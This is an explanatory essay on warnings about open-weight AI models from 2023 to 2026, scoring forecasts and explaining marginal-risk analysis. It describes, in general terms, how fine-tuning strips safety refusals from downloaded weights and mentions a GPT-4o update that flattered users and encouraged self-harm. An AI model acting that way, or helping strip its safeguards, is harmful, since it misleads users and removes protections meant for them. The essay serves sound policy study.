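# Catastrophe warnings about open-weight AI models, 2023 to 2026, and what followed

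## What open-weight models are and which releases raised alarm

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and alter. The image generator Stable Diffusion (2022) and Meta's language model LLaMA (2023) made the idea widely known. By 2026, companies in China, the United States and Europe were publishing the weights of large text models. At almost every step, some people warned that the releases would lead to mass fraud, malware, abuse imagery or cyberattacks, or help people develop biological weapons, while others replied that the evidence did not yet support the warnings. Judging who was right requires knowing what a developer gives up by publishing weights and what a warning must contain to be checked.

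### Weights, training and refusals

A language model predicts the next word in a text, adds that word to the text, and predicts again, which is how it can write an email or a computer program. It makes its predictions using weights, which are billions of numbers that are useless at first. In training, the developer runs text through the model, compares each prediction with the word that really followed, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the next prediction better. Meta trained the two largest versions of LLaMA on 1.4 trillion tokens, which are pieces of words, according to its *Introducing LLaMA* (2023). The trained weights are stored in a set of files, which anyone can copy as easily as any other file.

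A model at this stage only continues text. Developers teach it to answer questions helpfully, or to decline to answer, through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. To teach it to refuse requests for phishing emails, for instance, a developer can show it many such requests, each paired with a polite refusal.

The refusal is then stored in the same numbers as everything else the model can do. It is a learned tendency, not a separate mechanism that a developer could strengthen, and anyone who has the weights can remove it by training the model on examples of answering instead of refusing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) argues that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so defenders can only hope to make the work tedious. Companies also use filters, which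 are separate programs that check each request and each answer. These are even easier to remove, since a person running the model at home can leave them out.

People often call these models "open source", which is usually wrong. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that most developers publish the weights but withhold the training data and training code, and that some attach restrictive licences. The distinction matters little for misuse, because the weights are enough to run the model and to change it.

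### What a developer loses on release

A closed model is available only through its developer's service, either in an app or through an API, which lets other software send it requests. The developer can read users' requests, ban accounts, quickly tighten filters or take the model down.

OpenAI has released both closed and open-weight models. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version. In August 2025 it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which was later downloaded more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. If testers had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have made anyone install it.

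Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where most people get model files, can delete a model after its release. Bengio and colleagues regard this as a significant barrier to casual misusers. Deletion does little to stop a determined person once someone has stored a copy elsewhere.

A company that runs a closed model can search its logs for criminal use and publish what it finds. Nobody has such logs for an open-weight model that runs on thousands of private machines, so a lack of reported misuse is weaker evidence of safety for an open-weight model than for a closed one.

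This loss of control also makes open weights useful. A hospital can run a model without sending patient records to another company, and a small team can adapt one to a language that no large developer serves. The release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 let independent researchers run safety studies on a model close to the best of its day. Closed models can be misused too. Users trick them with cleverly worded prompts into answering requests they are meant to refuse, and Casper and colleagues note that several demonstrations of harmful fine-tuning used services sold by developers of closed models. In those cases, however, the developer can monitor use and shut down the service.

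### Three ways of using the same model

Two people who say they use Kimi or DeepSeek may be doing quite different things, and evidence about one use may not apply to the other.

A user may run the published weights at home or on rented servers, where the developer can't see what they do. The model's trained refusals remain because they are part of the weights. Most people lack the hardware to run large models. The largest LLaMA has 65 billion parameters, which take up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, puts its weights at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, which is far beyond a single consumer machine. A criminal group could still rent servers to run it.

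A user may download a copy that someone else has already altered and uploaded, either by training away the model's refusals or by training in some harmful skill. Copies with the refusals removed are usually called "uncensored", and Casper and colleagues refer to thousands of them among text models. Downloading an altered copy takes much less technical skill than making one, so an estimate of how hard it is to remove safeguards doesn't show how many people can get a model without them.

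Makers also offer models as a hosted service, which runs on the company's own servers so that users never handle the weights. Kimi K3 was available only through Moonshot's API for its first weeks in July 2026, before the company released the weights on 27 July, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. On the hosted service, Moonshot can monitor use, filter content and ban users much as OpenAI can. If a fraudster uses the maker's app, open weights did not cause the fraud, since the company could offer the same app without releasing the weights. Similarly, when a hosted service refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from a filter on the service, and the downloaded model may still answer.

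Other companies can also run the weights and sell access to them. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 allows this, but a hosting business with more than $20 million in yearly revenue must first sign a separate agreement. A host can monitor its customers if it chooses to, but the model's maker can't see or control their accounts. When a news item gives only the model's name, readers can't tell who was running it or whether anyone was monitoring its use.

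### How LLaMA leaked

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Researchers had to apply for access, which Meta granted case by case, and the licence prohibited commercial use. Meta said these terms were partly meant to prevent misuse.

The arrangement lasted a week, until someone posted a torrent of the weights on the anonymous forum 4chan on Friday 3 March. (A torrent lets downloaders fetch pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central server to switch off.) The same day, a user proposed on Meta's GitHub page that the company add the link to its official instructions. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* cites an engineer, Matthew Di Ferrante, who compared the leaked files with the official ones and found that they matched. Meta did not deny the leak. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language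 Model Leaks Online*, it acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its way of sharing models. It then sent takedown requests to Hugging Face on 6 March and to GitHub on 20 March. Both complied, but the torrents kept circulating.

Nobody has established from the published accounts who leaked the LLaMA weights or why. In *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) thought that thousands of people had access to the weights, so at least one was very likely to pass them on. That is a fair reading, and it suggests that sharing weights confidentially with a large group does little more than delay their publication by a few days.

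CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* called the leaked Meta model the most powerful language model then available to the public. It was a raw model, without the fine-tuning that makes a chatbot pleasant to talk to. Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that most people didn't own the hardware to run the largest version. But the 13-billion-parameter version ran on one professional graphics chip, which anyone could rent for a few dollars an hour. By Meta's own figures, that version beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 on many tests.

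### The releases that drew warnings

Stability AI had already published an image model, Stable Diffusion, in 2022. In a letter about the LLaMA leak, the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023) reminded Meta that people had used Stable Diffusion to make violent and sexual images, including pornographic fakes of real people. After the LLaMA leak, nearly every alarm concerned a deliberate release.

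| Weights public | Model | Developer | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Stable Diffusion | Stability AI | A capable image generator that anyone could run and alter |
| 3 March 2023 | LLaMA | Meta | A leak; up to 65 billion parameters |
| 18 July 2023 | Llama 2 | Meta | Open download, many commercial uses, a version fine-tuned for chat |
| 18 April 2024 | Llama 3 | Meta | Much more training data: about 15 trillion tokens |
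| 23 July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Meta | Up to 405 billion parameters |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | A Chinese model comparable to OpenAI's o1 on a number of tests |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | The company's first open weights since GPT-2 in 2019 |
| 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (Zhipu) | Another large Chinese text model |
| 27 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion parameters |

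The largest model on the list grew about forty-three-fold from LLaMA to Kimi K3. Size is a poor measure of danger, but after that much growth a finding about LLaMA can't be assumed to apply to Kimi K3. Kimi K3 scored close to the leading American models of summer 2026 on popular benchmarks, though The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that its cyber skills were far behind theirs in a British test.

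In 2023, critics in Washington criticized an American company as careless. By July 2026, the debate was over whether the United States should ban Chinese open models, as described in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026). Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and the French company Mistral released those of its Large 4 the same week, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

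### How to score a warning

Many of the warnings about these models sound like predictions, but only some can be checked. A checkable warning has to include a harm, the model or level of ability expected to cause it, a period, and something an outsider could observe, such as court cases, a police count or a security firm's account of an attack. Context may supply a missing part, as when a warning refers to "this release" and everyone knows which release the speaker meant.

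A warning is *borne out* if the observable outcome it predicts occurs within the stated period. Suppose someone had warned in 2022 that within three years people would be altering open image models to make sexual abuse imagery of children, and that child-protection bodies would be finding the results. That warning has all four parts, and it would have been borne out. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making such material synthetically. The score records only that the harm occurred. It doesn't measure how much of the harm would have happened without the release, a separate question that researchers call marginal risk.

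A warning was *not borne out* if its period has ended and people looked where the harm should have appeared but didn't find it. For example, suppose someone had warned that GPT-J, an open model from 2021 only slightly weaker than LLaMA, would lead to a documented wave of scams and disinformation by March 2023. When Narayanan and Kapoor looked at that point, they knew of no documented case of malicious use, apart from a research study. They doubted that such use was merely hidden, because so much careless use had come to light, including machine-written stories that swamped a science-fiction magazine. A colleague, Matt Salganik, objected that malicious users might be harder to spot than careless ones. They thought this possible but implausible, because software can detect machine-written text fairly well in bulk. That reasoning works for spam and propaganda, which have to reach the public,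 but less well for a private copy that helps someone find software flaws, so a verdict of "not borne out" is more reliable for some harms than for others.

The same sceptical essay proposed a way to test its view. It said that if there were still no reports of malicious misuse after the next few months, people should rethink the danger. A later addition said that malware built with language models and used in actual attacks would count against open release.

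A warning is *not yet due* while its period is still running, or while no open-weight model has reached the ability it describes. For example, nobody in November 2026 could judge this invented warning right or wrong: "By the end of 2027 investigators will trace a major power cut to an attack run with a downloaded model." Real warnings more often depend on ability than on a date. Casper and colleagues write that open-weight models "could soon cross critical capability thresholds", meaning the levels of dangerous skill at which developers say a model needs stronger protection. They base this on an estimate that open models trail closed ones by six to twelve months. Years of little harm from weaker models don't refute a claim like that. But "soon" eventually expires, and a warning that its author renews with each release without ever giving a date ends up in the last category.

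That category is *too vague to score*. The senators who wrote to Meta found it "easy to imagine" spammers adopting LLaMA, which was true but not a prediction. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish came closer to one when he wrote after the leak: "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts." He named the harm, the context made the model clear, and his tone suggested that the wait would be short. But "loads" is not a number, and a person who receives a phishing email usually can't tell which model wrote it, or whether any did. Ladish may well have been right. Other statements from that week were already true when made, but they were about access. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution correctly told CyberScoop that LLaMA was now accessible to every malicious actor who went looking for it, but that leaves open how many looked and what they managed to do.

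## What the warnings said, and whether they meant current or future models

On 6 June 2023, three months after the LLaMA leak, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg as the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Most warnings about open models are a sentence or two from an interview, but their letter is five pages long, enough to distinguish the senators' outright claims from their hedged ones.

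### The senators' letter

The senators feared more of the crimes that people were already committing, and they named spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations, harassment and obscene material involving children. They didn't mention biological weapons or any other attack that could kill many people at once.

They were definite about LLaMA itself, calling its spread a "significant increase" in the sophistication of the models open to the public and saying Meta had done little to stop it from helping criminals. As an example, they said ChatGPT refused to write a note pretending to be someone's son and asking for money, while LLaMA wrote it. LLaMA also gave answers involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism. This behavior is unsurprising in a raw model, and most fraudsters could write such a note without help.

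The senators said much less about what people had done with LLaMA, citing only two cases. Some users had generated Tinder profiles and automated their conversations on the app, and Stanford researchers had taken down Alpaca, a chatbot they built from LLaMA, because it gave wrong and troubling answers. The second case isn't misuse. The senators had every reason to cite anything worse they knew of.

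The senators' examples of serious harm came from other systems, mainly Stable Diffusion, which people had used to make pornographic fakes. The precedent is real, but it is a weaker guide to text models than to image models. Software does nearly everything needed to make a sexual fake of a real person, and the fake does harm as soon as someone shares it, whereas a phishing email still has to reach someone who believes it. The senators also misreported a figure. They wrote that the fakes feature women "96% of the time", but the headline of the article they cited gives 96% as the share of deepfake videos that are pornographic.

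The senators' remaining examples involved ChatGPT, a closed model, which people had already used for malware, phishing, fraud and obscene content involving children. These examples fit poorly in a complaint about open release, but the senators argued that a company can update and control a closed model more effectively, at least "at this stage of technology's development".

They also hedged elsewhere, writing that the full scope of LLaMA's possible abuse "remains to be seen" and spending a paragraph on the benefits of openness, such as letting outsiders find and fix flaws. In one of their nine questions, they looked ahead to stronger models and asked whether Meta had guidelines for withholding a model that is highly capable at particular tasks.

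Adam Thierer, a policy analyst quoted in the R Street Institute's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, focused more on the letter's tone than on its hedges. He called it a "nasty gram" with an unspoken "or else" and expected lawmakers to next pressure the companies that host open models.

### Warnings about models already in use

Jeffrey Ladish's forecast of spam and phishing was the plainest warning about LLaMA. The Verge also quoted him as saying of Meta, "Open sourcing these models was a terrible idea." An essay in Communications of the ACM, written just after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, had made a broader prediction, that society was "almost certain to be overrun by a tidal wave of misinformation". Meta had published an earlier model, Galactica, along with a description of how it was made, and ChatGPT could produce much the same nonsense. On that account, the misinformation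 would have come with or without open weights, so whether it came would be a poor test of them.

By contrast, advocates of open research thought the leak would push developers into building safeguards, as Fortune (2023) reported on 8 March.

Blumenthal cited a firmer case at his subcommittee's hearing on AI regulation on 25 July 2023. According to the transcript published by Tech Policy Press, he told the witnesses that a group had made a version of Stable Diffusion expressly to produce sexual images of people without their consent. He was reporting harm already done, again involving images.

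### Warnings about models still to come

Asked in March 2023 about OpenAI's growing secrecy, Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share its research openly (quoted in Fortune, 2023). He argued that it makes no sense to open-source artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that can learn any intellectual task a human can, if AGI is going to be "unbelievably potent".

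In that interview, he said that "at some point" it would be quite easy to do a great deal of harm with such models, but he gave no date. He also expected it to be "completely obvious to everyone" within a few years that open-sourcing AI was unwise. Those years have passed, and he was wrong. OpenAI itself published open weights in August 2025 and signed an industry letter defending them in July 2026.

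In a Stanford talk published by STVP (2024), the university's entrepreneurship programme, the speaker made the same argument more fully. The speaker acknowledged that openness prevents a few companies from concentrating power, and that companies have commercial reasons to oppose it, but objected that, in the longer term, an AI might carry out a biological project on its own when told to.

The most detailed forecast came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, at the July hearing. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, divided the risks of AI by date. He wrote that misinformation and bias were already present, that large-scale misuse of biology was two to three years away, and that threats to humanity as a whole would come later and were harder to judge.

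His argument for the middle period began with the growth in AI systems' power, which he measured roughly by multiplying the number of chips used to train a system, the speed of those chips and the effectiveness of the algorithms. The number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of algorithms was doubling every year. Multiplying his figures gives growth of about six to twenty times a year.

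Amodei needed more than that sum to judge how much a model must grow before it can help make a weapon. He relied on a six-month study that Anthropic had run with biosecurity experts and described only in outline. Some steps in causing harm with biology require knowledge that isn't in textbooks or on Google, and the study examined whether AI could supply it. The systems of 2023 could fill in some of the steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw a substantial risk that systems two to three years on would fill in all of them, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place".

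In his written testimony, Amodei said bad actors could build their own AI system, steal one, or adapt an open-source model "if powerful enough open-source models become available". When Blumenthal asked about open release near the end of the hearing, Amodei said that smaller and medium-sized models weren't seriously dangerous, and that the risks of everything released so far were "relatively limited". Llama 2 had been released a week earlier. He said of open release up to that point, "I'm not sure I have an objection," but he worried about the path it was on, which he called very dangerous.

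The other two witnesses used nuclear comparisons. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, stressed that only a tiny minority of open-source code could be dangerous, then relayed a question from his colleague Geoffrey Hinton, who had asked whether you would allow people to open-source nuclear bombs if they were software. Stuart Russell of Berkeley imagined a company selling enriched uranium in supermarkets with a warning not to keep too much in one place. He argued that the warning wouldn't excuse the seller from liability, and he thought the open-source community should consider whether it was liable too.

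Later that year, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) turned this kind of worry into a policy argument in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They defined a highly capable model as one that performs well across a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a human or better. This definition tied their warning to a fixed level of ability. They avoided the more common term "frontier model" because the frontier moves every few months, and a model that can help build a weapon remains dangerous after better ones have overtaken it.

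Seger and colleagues thought that current models arguably fell short of being too dangerous to release. They called it prudent to assume that the next generation "could" reach that point, which is a weaker claim than saying it probably would. They also admitted that nobody knew how to tell when a model had reached it. In a later interview, Hear This Idea's *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI*, Seger said that most people accept that some model will one day be too dangerous to release, and that they will debate "until the end of time" what "one day" means. The paper's more modest forecast, that weights would leak often because the files were small enough to pass around, is easier to check. Nearly all the later alarms, though, were about deliberate releases.

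Hinton's own statements are the hardest to classify as being about current or future models. After a lecture in Cambridge in May 2023, he told Tech Monitor that open source "enables more crazies to do crazy things" with AI. He thought it might be better if a few big companies developed the technology, "if these things are going to be dangerous". By February 2024 he had dropped that condition. Balakrishnan and McIntyre (2024), in *AI can’t be slowed down, Hinton says*, reported his remark in Toronto that open-sourcing big models "is like being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack". He didn't say how big a model he had in mind. If he meant the models that people could download that winter, the comparison was greatly exaggerated, because nuclear weapons can kill large numbers of people and no one had shown that those models could help anyone do so. If he meant much stronger successors,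 he was making Seger's argument in more colourful language.

The law professor Lawrence Lessig also used a nuclear analogy. In Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, written after the release of Llama 3, he said that current models were unlikely to pose a significant risk but that future ones might. An experiment by Gopal and colleagues with an altered Llama 2 suggested that the biological danger was closer to the present, but the best-known speakers of 2023 mostly described it as a future danger.

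### How the conditions disappeared in the retelling

Amodei had attached two conditions to his biological warning, a period of two to three years and a lack of guardrails. Reporters often kept the time frame but left out the guardrails. The next day, TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) added "that could cause human extinction" to its headline, though the article was about a medium-term risk and the testimony had placed extinction in a later, more speculative period. The Washington Times (2023) opened by reporting a warning that new AI tools "will fuel the proliferation of bioweapons" in the not-too-distant future. Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* used the near end of his range, "as little as two years". The headline on Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered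 Weapons* (2023) gave no time frame, though the article did. Fox News did better, reporting a chief executive's warning that AI "could be just a few years away" from giving bad actors this capacity.

Like the journalists, Blumenthal mixed up the timelines for different risks. During the hearing he told the witnesses that they all seemed to agree superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away", then imagined one that designs a pandemic virus by itself. Amodei replied that the two to three years applied to the biological risks, and that truly autonomous systems would take longer. Bengio said it could be a few years or a couple of decades.

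Similarly, Sutskever had spoken of a future point at which harm would be easy, but Business Insider introduced his remark with "growing concern" about the misuse of tools like ChatGPT. Within hours of the senators' letter, Senator Hawley's office published *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), which opened with the accusations against Meta but without the letter's hedges. The paragraph on the value of open source appeared only in the full text below.

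By the dates Amodei gave, 2024 was too early to tell whether his 2023 warning about AI and bioweapons was right. Someone who remembers it as a warning of immediate danger, and who saw no such weapons in 2024, will conclude that he was wrong.

### The people who expected little harm

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor answered the first wave of alarm within two weeks of the LLaMA announcement. In *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, they concluded that the cost of writing isn't what holds back people who spread lies or send spam. Propagandists can already produce lies cheaply, and a spammer's problem is finding the few people who will fall for the trick. By this reasoning, a free text generator shouldn't change much.

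Narayanan and Kapoor had partly relied on a paper by Cormac Herley, who argued that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only gullible people reply. Jenna Burrell, who had done years of fieldwork on the subject, objected that the scammers' stories had become more plausible over time, and Narayanan and Kapoor published her correction. Their broader point about bottlenecks doesn't depend on Herley's argument. They also conceded that a model that holds a personalised conversation with its target might be a bigger threat than one that mass-produces messages.

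They took no position on whether companies should open-source language models, and said only that a lower risk of misuse would count in favour of doing so. They also warned readers to be suspicious of claims of misuse made without evidence, since companies selling closed models profit from such claims.

The senators' letter is a fair check on the test Narayanan and Kapoor had set for the months after the leak, because Blumenthal and Hawley were looking for evidence against LLaMA and the example they found involved Tinder. The letter supports Narayanan and Kapoor for the spring of 2023 but is little evidence about later models.

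In February 2024, a TIME interviewer asked Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, how he could be sure that open release wouldn't put very powerful tools into the wrong hands. LeCun called many such fears "basically complete fantasy" and cited a RAND Corporation study which, he said, had found that current systems don't make it easier to come up with bioweapons. Amodei had told the Senate much the same about current systems, so the study couldn't settle their disagreement about more powerful ones.

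LeCun also argued that terrorists would need 2,000 graphics chips somewhere nobody could detect them, along with money and talent, according to Benzinga's *Here's Why Meta's Chief AI Scientist Is Not Worried* (December 2023). Those requirements are an obstacle to training a large model from scratch, but someone who downloads a finished model needs far fewer chips.

LeCun made a better argument, about defence, in an interview published by Perrigo. He predicted a contest of "my good AI against your bad AI", which the good side would win by having smarter systems, much as societies rely on police and armies. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, and that open release would end that monopoly. LeCun replied that in the United States you can buy a gun anywhere.

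Seger and colleagues had given reasons to expect the opposite. Volunteers who find a flaw in ordinary open-source software can usually write and distribute a fix, but flaws in an AI model take longer to study and are rarely simple to fix. LeCun's view seems most plausible for cyberattacks, where defenders can use the same model to look for holes before attackers do. It is much less convincing for a biological virus, because giving defenders a more capable model doesn't much shorten the time it takes to vaccinate a country.

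LeCun also wrote that people feared AI only because they believed in a "hard take-off", in which a superintelligent machine dooms humanity the moment someone turns it on. NonZero Newsletter pointed out in reply that many critics of open release had more ordinary fears, such as a person using a model to engineer a bioweapon or crash the financial system, neither of which requires a machine with plans of its own. LeCun told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the worse danger was a few companies controlling what everyone reads (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). That is a reason to accept some misuse, and it would hold even if the misuse turned out to be serious.

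In 2026, LeCun still argued that fears around AI were overblown. Belshaw (2026) endorsed that point in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, when introducing a transcript of LeCun's speech at a United Nations event that year. The sceptics' claims need dates as much as the warnings do. "Current systems can't help" was a statement about early 2024, and it doesn't apply to later models just because the same person is still making it.

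### Which statements can be scored

| Speaker | Date | Model meant | Harm | Period | Can it be scored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay in Communications of the ACM | Late 2022 | Galactica, ChatGPT and their like | A "tidal wave" of misinformation | None | No: no measure of a wave |
| Ladish | March 2023 | LLaMA | Personalised spam and phishing | Soon, by implication | No: no quantity |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | March 2023 | LLaMA | Less malicious use than people feared | "Next few months" | Yes, from public reports: it held up in that period |
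| Sutskever | March 2023 | Future AGI | "A great deal of harm" | "At some point" | No |
| Sutskever | March 2023 | AI in general | None: everyone will see that open release is unwise | "A few years" | Yes: not borne out |
| Hinton | May 2023 | Open models in general | "Crazy things" | None | No |
| Blumenthal and Hawley | June 2023 | LLaMA | Spam, fraud, malware, harassment, obscene material | None | No, apart from their claims about its answers |
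| Amodei | July 2023 | Frontier models of 2025–2026; open ones "if powerful enough" | Large-scale biological attack becomes feasible for more people | Two to three years | The ability, yes; an attack, no, since he didn't predict one |
| Seger and colleagues | 2023 | Highly capable models, perhaps the next generation | Biological and chemical weapons, attacks on infrastructure | "Near future" | Partly: it needs a test of ability |
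| LeCun | February 2024 | Current models | No help with bioweapons | The present | Yes, by experiment |
| Hinton | February 2024 | "Big models" | Likened to the sale of nuclear weapons | None | No |

Amodei's is the only warning in the table that names a catastrophic harm and a definite period.

### Amodei's date, from 2023 to 2026

Amodei's range of two to three years meant July 2025 to July 2026. At the hearing, he told the senators to think of 2025 and 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024". Without restraints on AI by then, he said, "we're gonna have a really bad time".

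On Anthropic's own danger scale, models at level two show early signs of dangerous abilities but don't yet pose a risk of catastrophe. At level three, access to a model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. In a conversation at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei agreed with the interviewer that Anthropic was at level two. Then, in May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and announced that it couldn't rule out level three. *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released*, a 2025 post written in response, describes the ability in question as giving significant help to people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

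That was twenty-two months after the testimony, close to what Amodei had forecast. But "couldn't rule out" is much weaker than a demonstration, and Amodei's own company made the judgement. Opus 4 was also a closed model with safeguards. In the same year, Amodei criticised how DeepSeek's open model handled questions about bioweapons.

In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some of the "least sensible voices" had risen to the top in 2023 and 2024 and called for extreme actions without evidence to justify them. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a post about open models, praises the essay but finds a "major blind spot" in its account of the years ahead.

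By June 2026 it was hard to tell from the news whether the danger had arrived. Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft AI's Mustafa Suleyman signed an open letter asking Congress for more safeguards. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported on it in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, under a headline stating that AI "is making it too easy" to design and create bioweapons. The same month, three years after the hearing, The Free Press Journal headlined another of Amodei's warnings with the words "biological risks may soon follow", which still placed the danger in the future.

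On 27 July 2026, two days after the three years ended, Amodei published a post on Anthropic's website. Kimi K3 had alarmed officials in Washington, and Anthropic had declined to sign the industry's letter supporting open weights. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those accusing the company of using safety to protect its business. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American firms from using open-weight models would do nothing about misuse, because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

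He gave no date in the post for the biological danger. He wrote that open models "potentially" carry a higher risk than closed ones, and that "sufficiently capable" models "may" be able to turn viruses into weapons quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He said mandatory testing before release should determine whether open models do add risk and whether developers can reduce it. He also mentioned new training methods that might make open models safer.

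His order of priorities had changed too. In 2023 he most wanted the senators to focus on the medium-term risks, above all biology. In 2026 he called misuse his "secondary concern", behind the risk that authoritarian governments would build stronger AI than the United States. He wrote that he had held these positions for many years, which is partly right, since his first recommendation in 2023 was to keep AI chips and models out of adversaries' hands.

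His position on bans is more consistent. In 2023 he asked for a law requiring new models to pass safety tests before release. Such a law wouldn't ban open weights, but it could keep the most capable models closed if they failed the tests. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes a few similar proposals, whose supporters regard any loss of open models as an unintended side effect.

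Critics who think Amodei keeps moving the date can point out that he gave one in 2023, that it has passed, and that he hasn't given a new one. He also runs a company that sells closed models. His defenders can reply that he predicted an ability rather than an attack, and only if nobody added guardrails, which companies including his own did. The Decoder called him "at least consistent" because he had also warned about his own models.

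The defenders are right that the date he gave in 2023 was for frontier models, and that he gave only a condition for open ones. But the guardrails clause is too convenient as a defence, because it allows a year without a catastrophe to count as proof that the guardrails worked. It also can't defend the warning for open models, since anyone can remove their safeguards. Astral Codex Ten puts the best open model about six months behind the best closed one. If Opus 4 had the ability that Anthropic couldn't rule out in May 2025, on that estimate an open model should have had it by about the end of 2025, with no company monitoring its use.

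## Marginal risk: measuring harm against what was already available

Even if an open model reached that level by the end of 2025, the added danger from its release would depend on what attackers could already get elsewhere. Few people who gave warnings in 2023 addressed this. The senators' example of a note from a fake son showed that a fraudster could misuse LLaMA, but it didn't show that fraudsters lacked other ways to get such notes.

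That October, Gopal and other researchers at MIT studied what an open model could tell a malicious user about making pandemic viruses. They found the answers alarming and advised against letting the weights of such models spread, but they didn't check how much of the information was already on the internet. Teams at RAND and OpenAI then compared people who had a language model with people who had the internet alone, and neither team found that the model made people significantly better at finding the information.

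In February 2024, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024), by 25 authors from 16 organisations, turned this complaint into a method. It defined marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. The group included Narayanan and Kapoor, who had doubted the alarm over LLaMA a year earlier. In a summary of the paper, Kapoor and colleagues called the MIT study a cautionary tale.

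### The six steps, worked for spear-phishing

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their method from threat modelling in computer security and tried it on a 2023 paper in which Julian Hazell argued that language models could help criminals carry out spear-phishing on a large scale. Spear-phishing is email fraud in which the sender tailors the message to one recipient, for example by mentioning a colleague or a recent purchase.

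The first step is to name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, since a lone fraudster and a state agency work differently. Hazell did this well, describing criminals with little skill who plan the campaign themselves and leave the writing to a model.

The next step is to estimate the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm occurs without open models. Hazell gave examples of successful scams but didn't estimate the overall damage from spear-phishing. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether doubling the amount of spear-phishing would be a nuisance or a disaster.

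The third step covers existing defences. Email providers scan messages and the network traffic of senders, and operating systems warn users about downloaded malware. These protections can work equally well against machine-written emails. Hazell mentioned some defences, but Kapoor and colleagues found little analysis of how well they work.

The method then assesses the added risk, which is the difference between what happens with open models and what would happen without them. Hazell gave no evidence on whether open models help a fraudster get past the protections in email services and operating systems. A convincing email written by a model may still land in the spam folder.

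The fifth step is to ask how easily defenders could respond, because they can improve their filters and use models too. Hazell discussed defences that use AI, but not whether defenders would need them in addition to existing ones. Finally, analysts should state their assumptions. An argument like Hazell's assumes that the filters fail, and it is much weaker if writing the messages was already cheap. He didn't examine either point explicitly.

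A hypothetical gang of two fraudsters writes 40 tailored emails a day. Filters stop three-quarters of them, so ten arrive, and one recipient in ten pays, which makes one victim a day. With an open model, the gang sends 400 emails a day and, if nothing else changes, finds ten victims, nine more than before. But if a closed chatbot would have written the same 400 emails, publishing the open model's weights added no victims. If the chatbot's developer would have cut the gang off after 120 emails, the gang would have found three victims without the open model, so the release added seven.

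Now suppose email providers notice the surge and start blocking 95% of the messages. The 400 emails then produce two victims a day, one more than the gang found by hand. The gang may also run out of time to answer the people who reply. So the same model adds nine, seven, one or no victims a day, depending on facts about chatbots, filters and fraudsters that testing the model's writing would not reveal.

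### What the earlier studies had left out

Kapoor and colleagues rated seven studies this way, one for each kind of misuse commonly associated with open models. In the table, "yes" means the study clearly covered the step.

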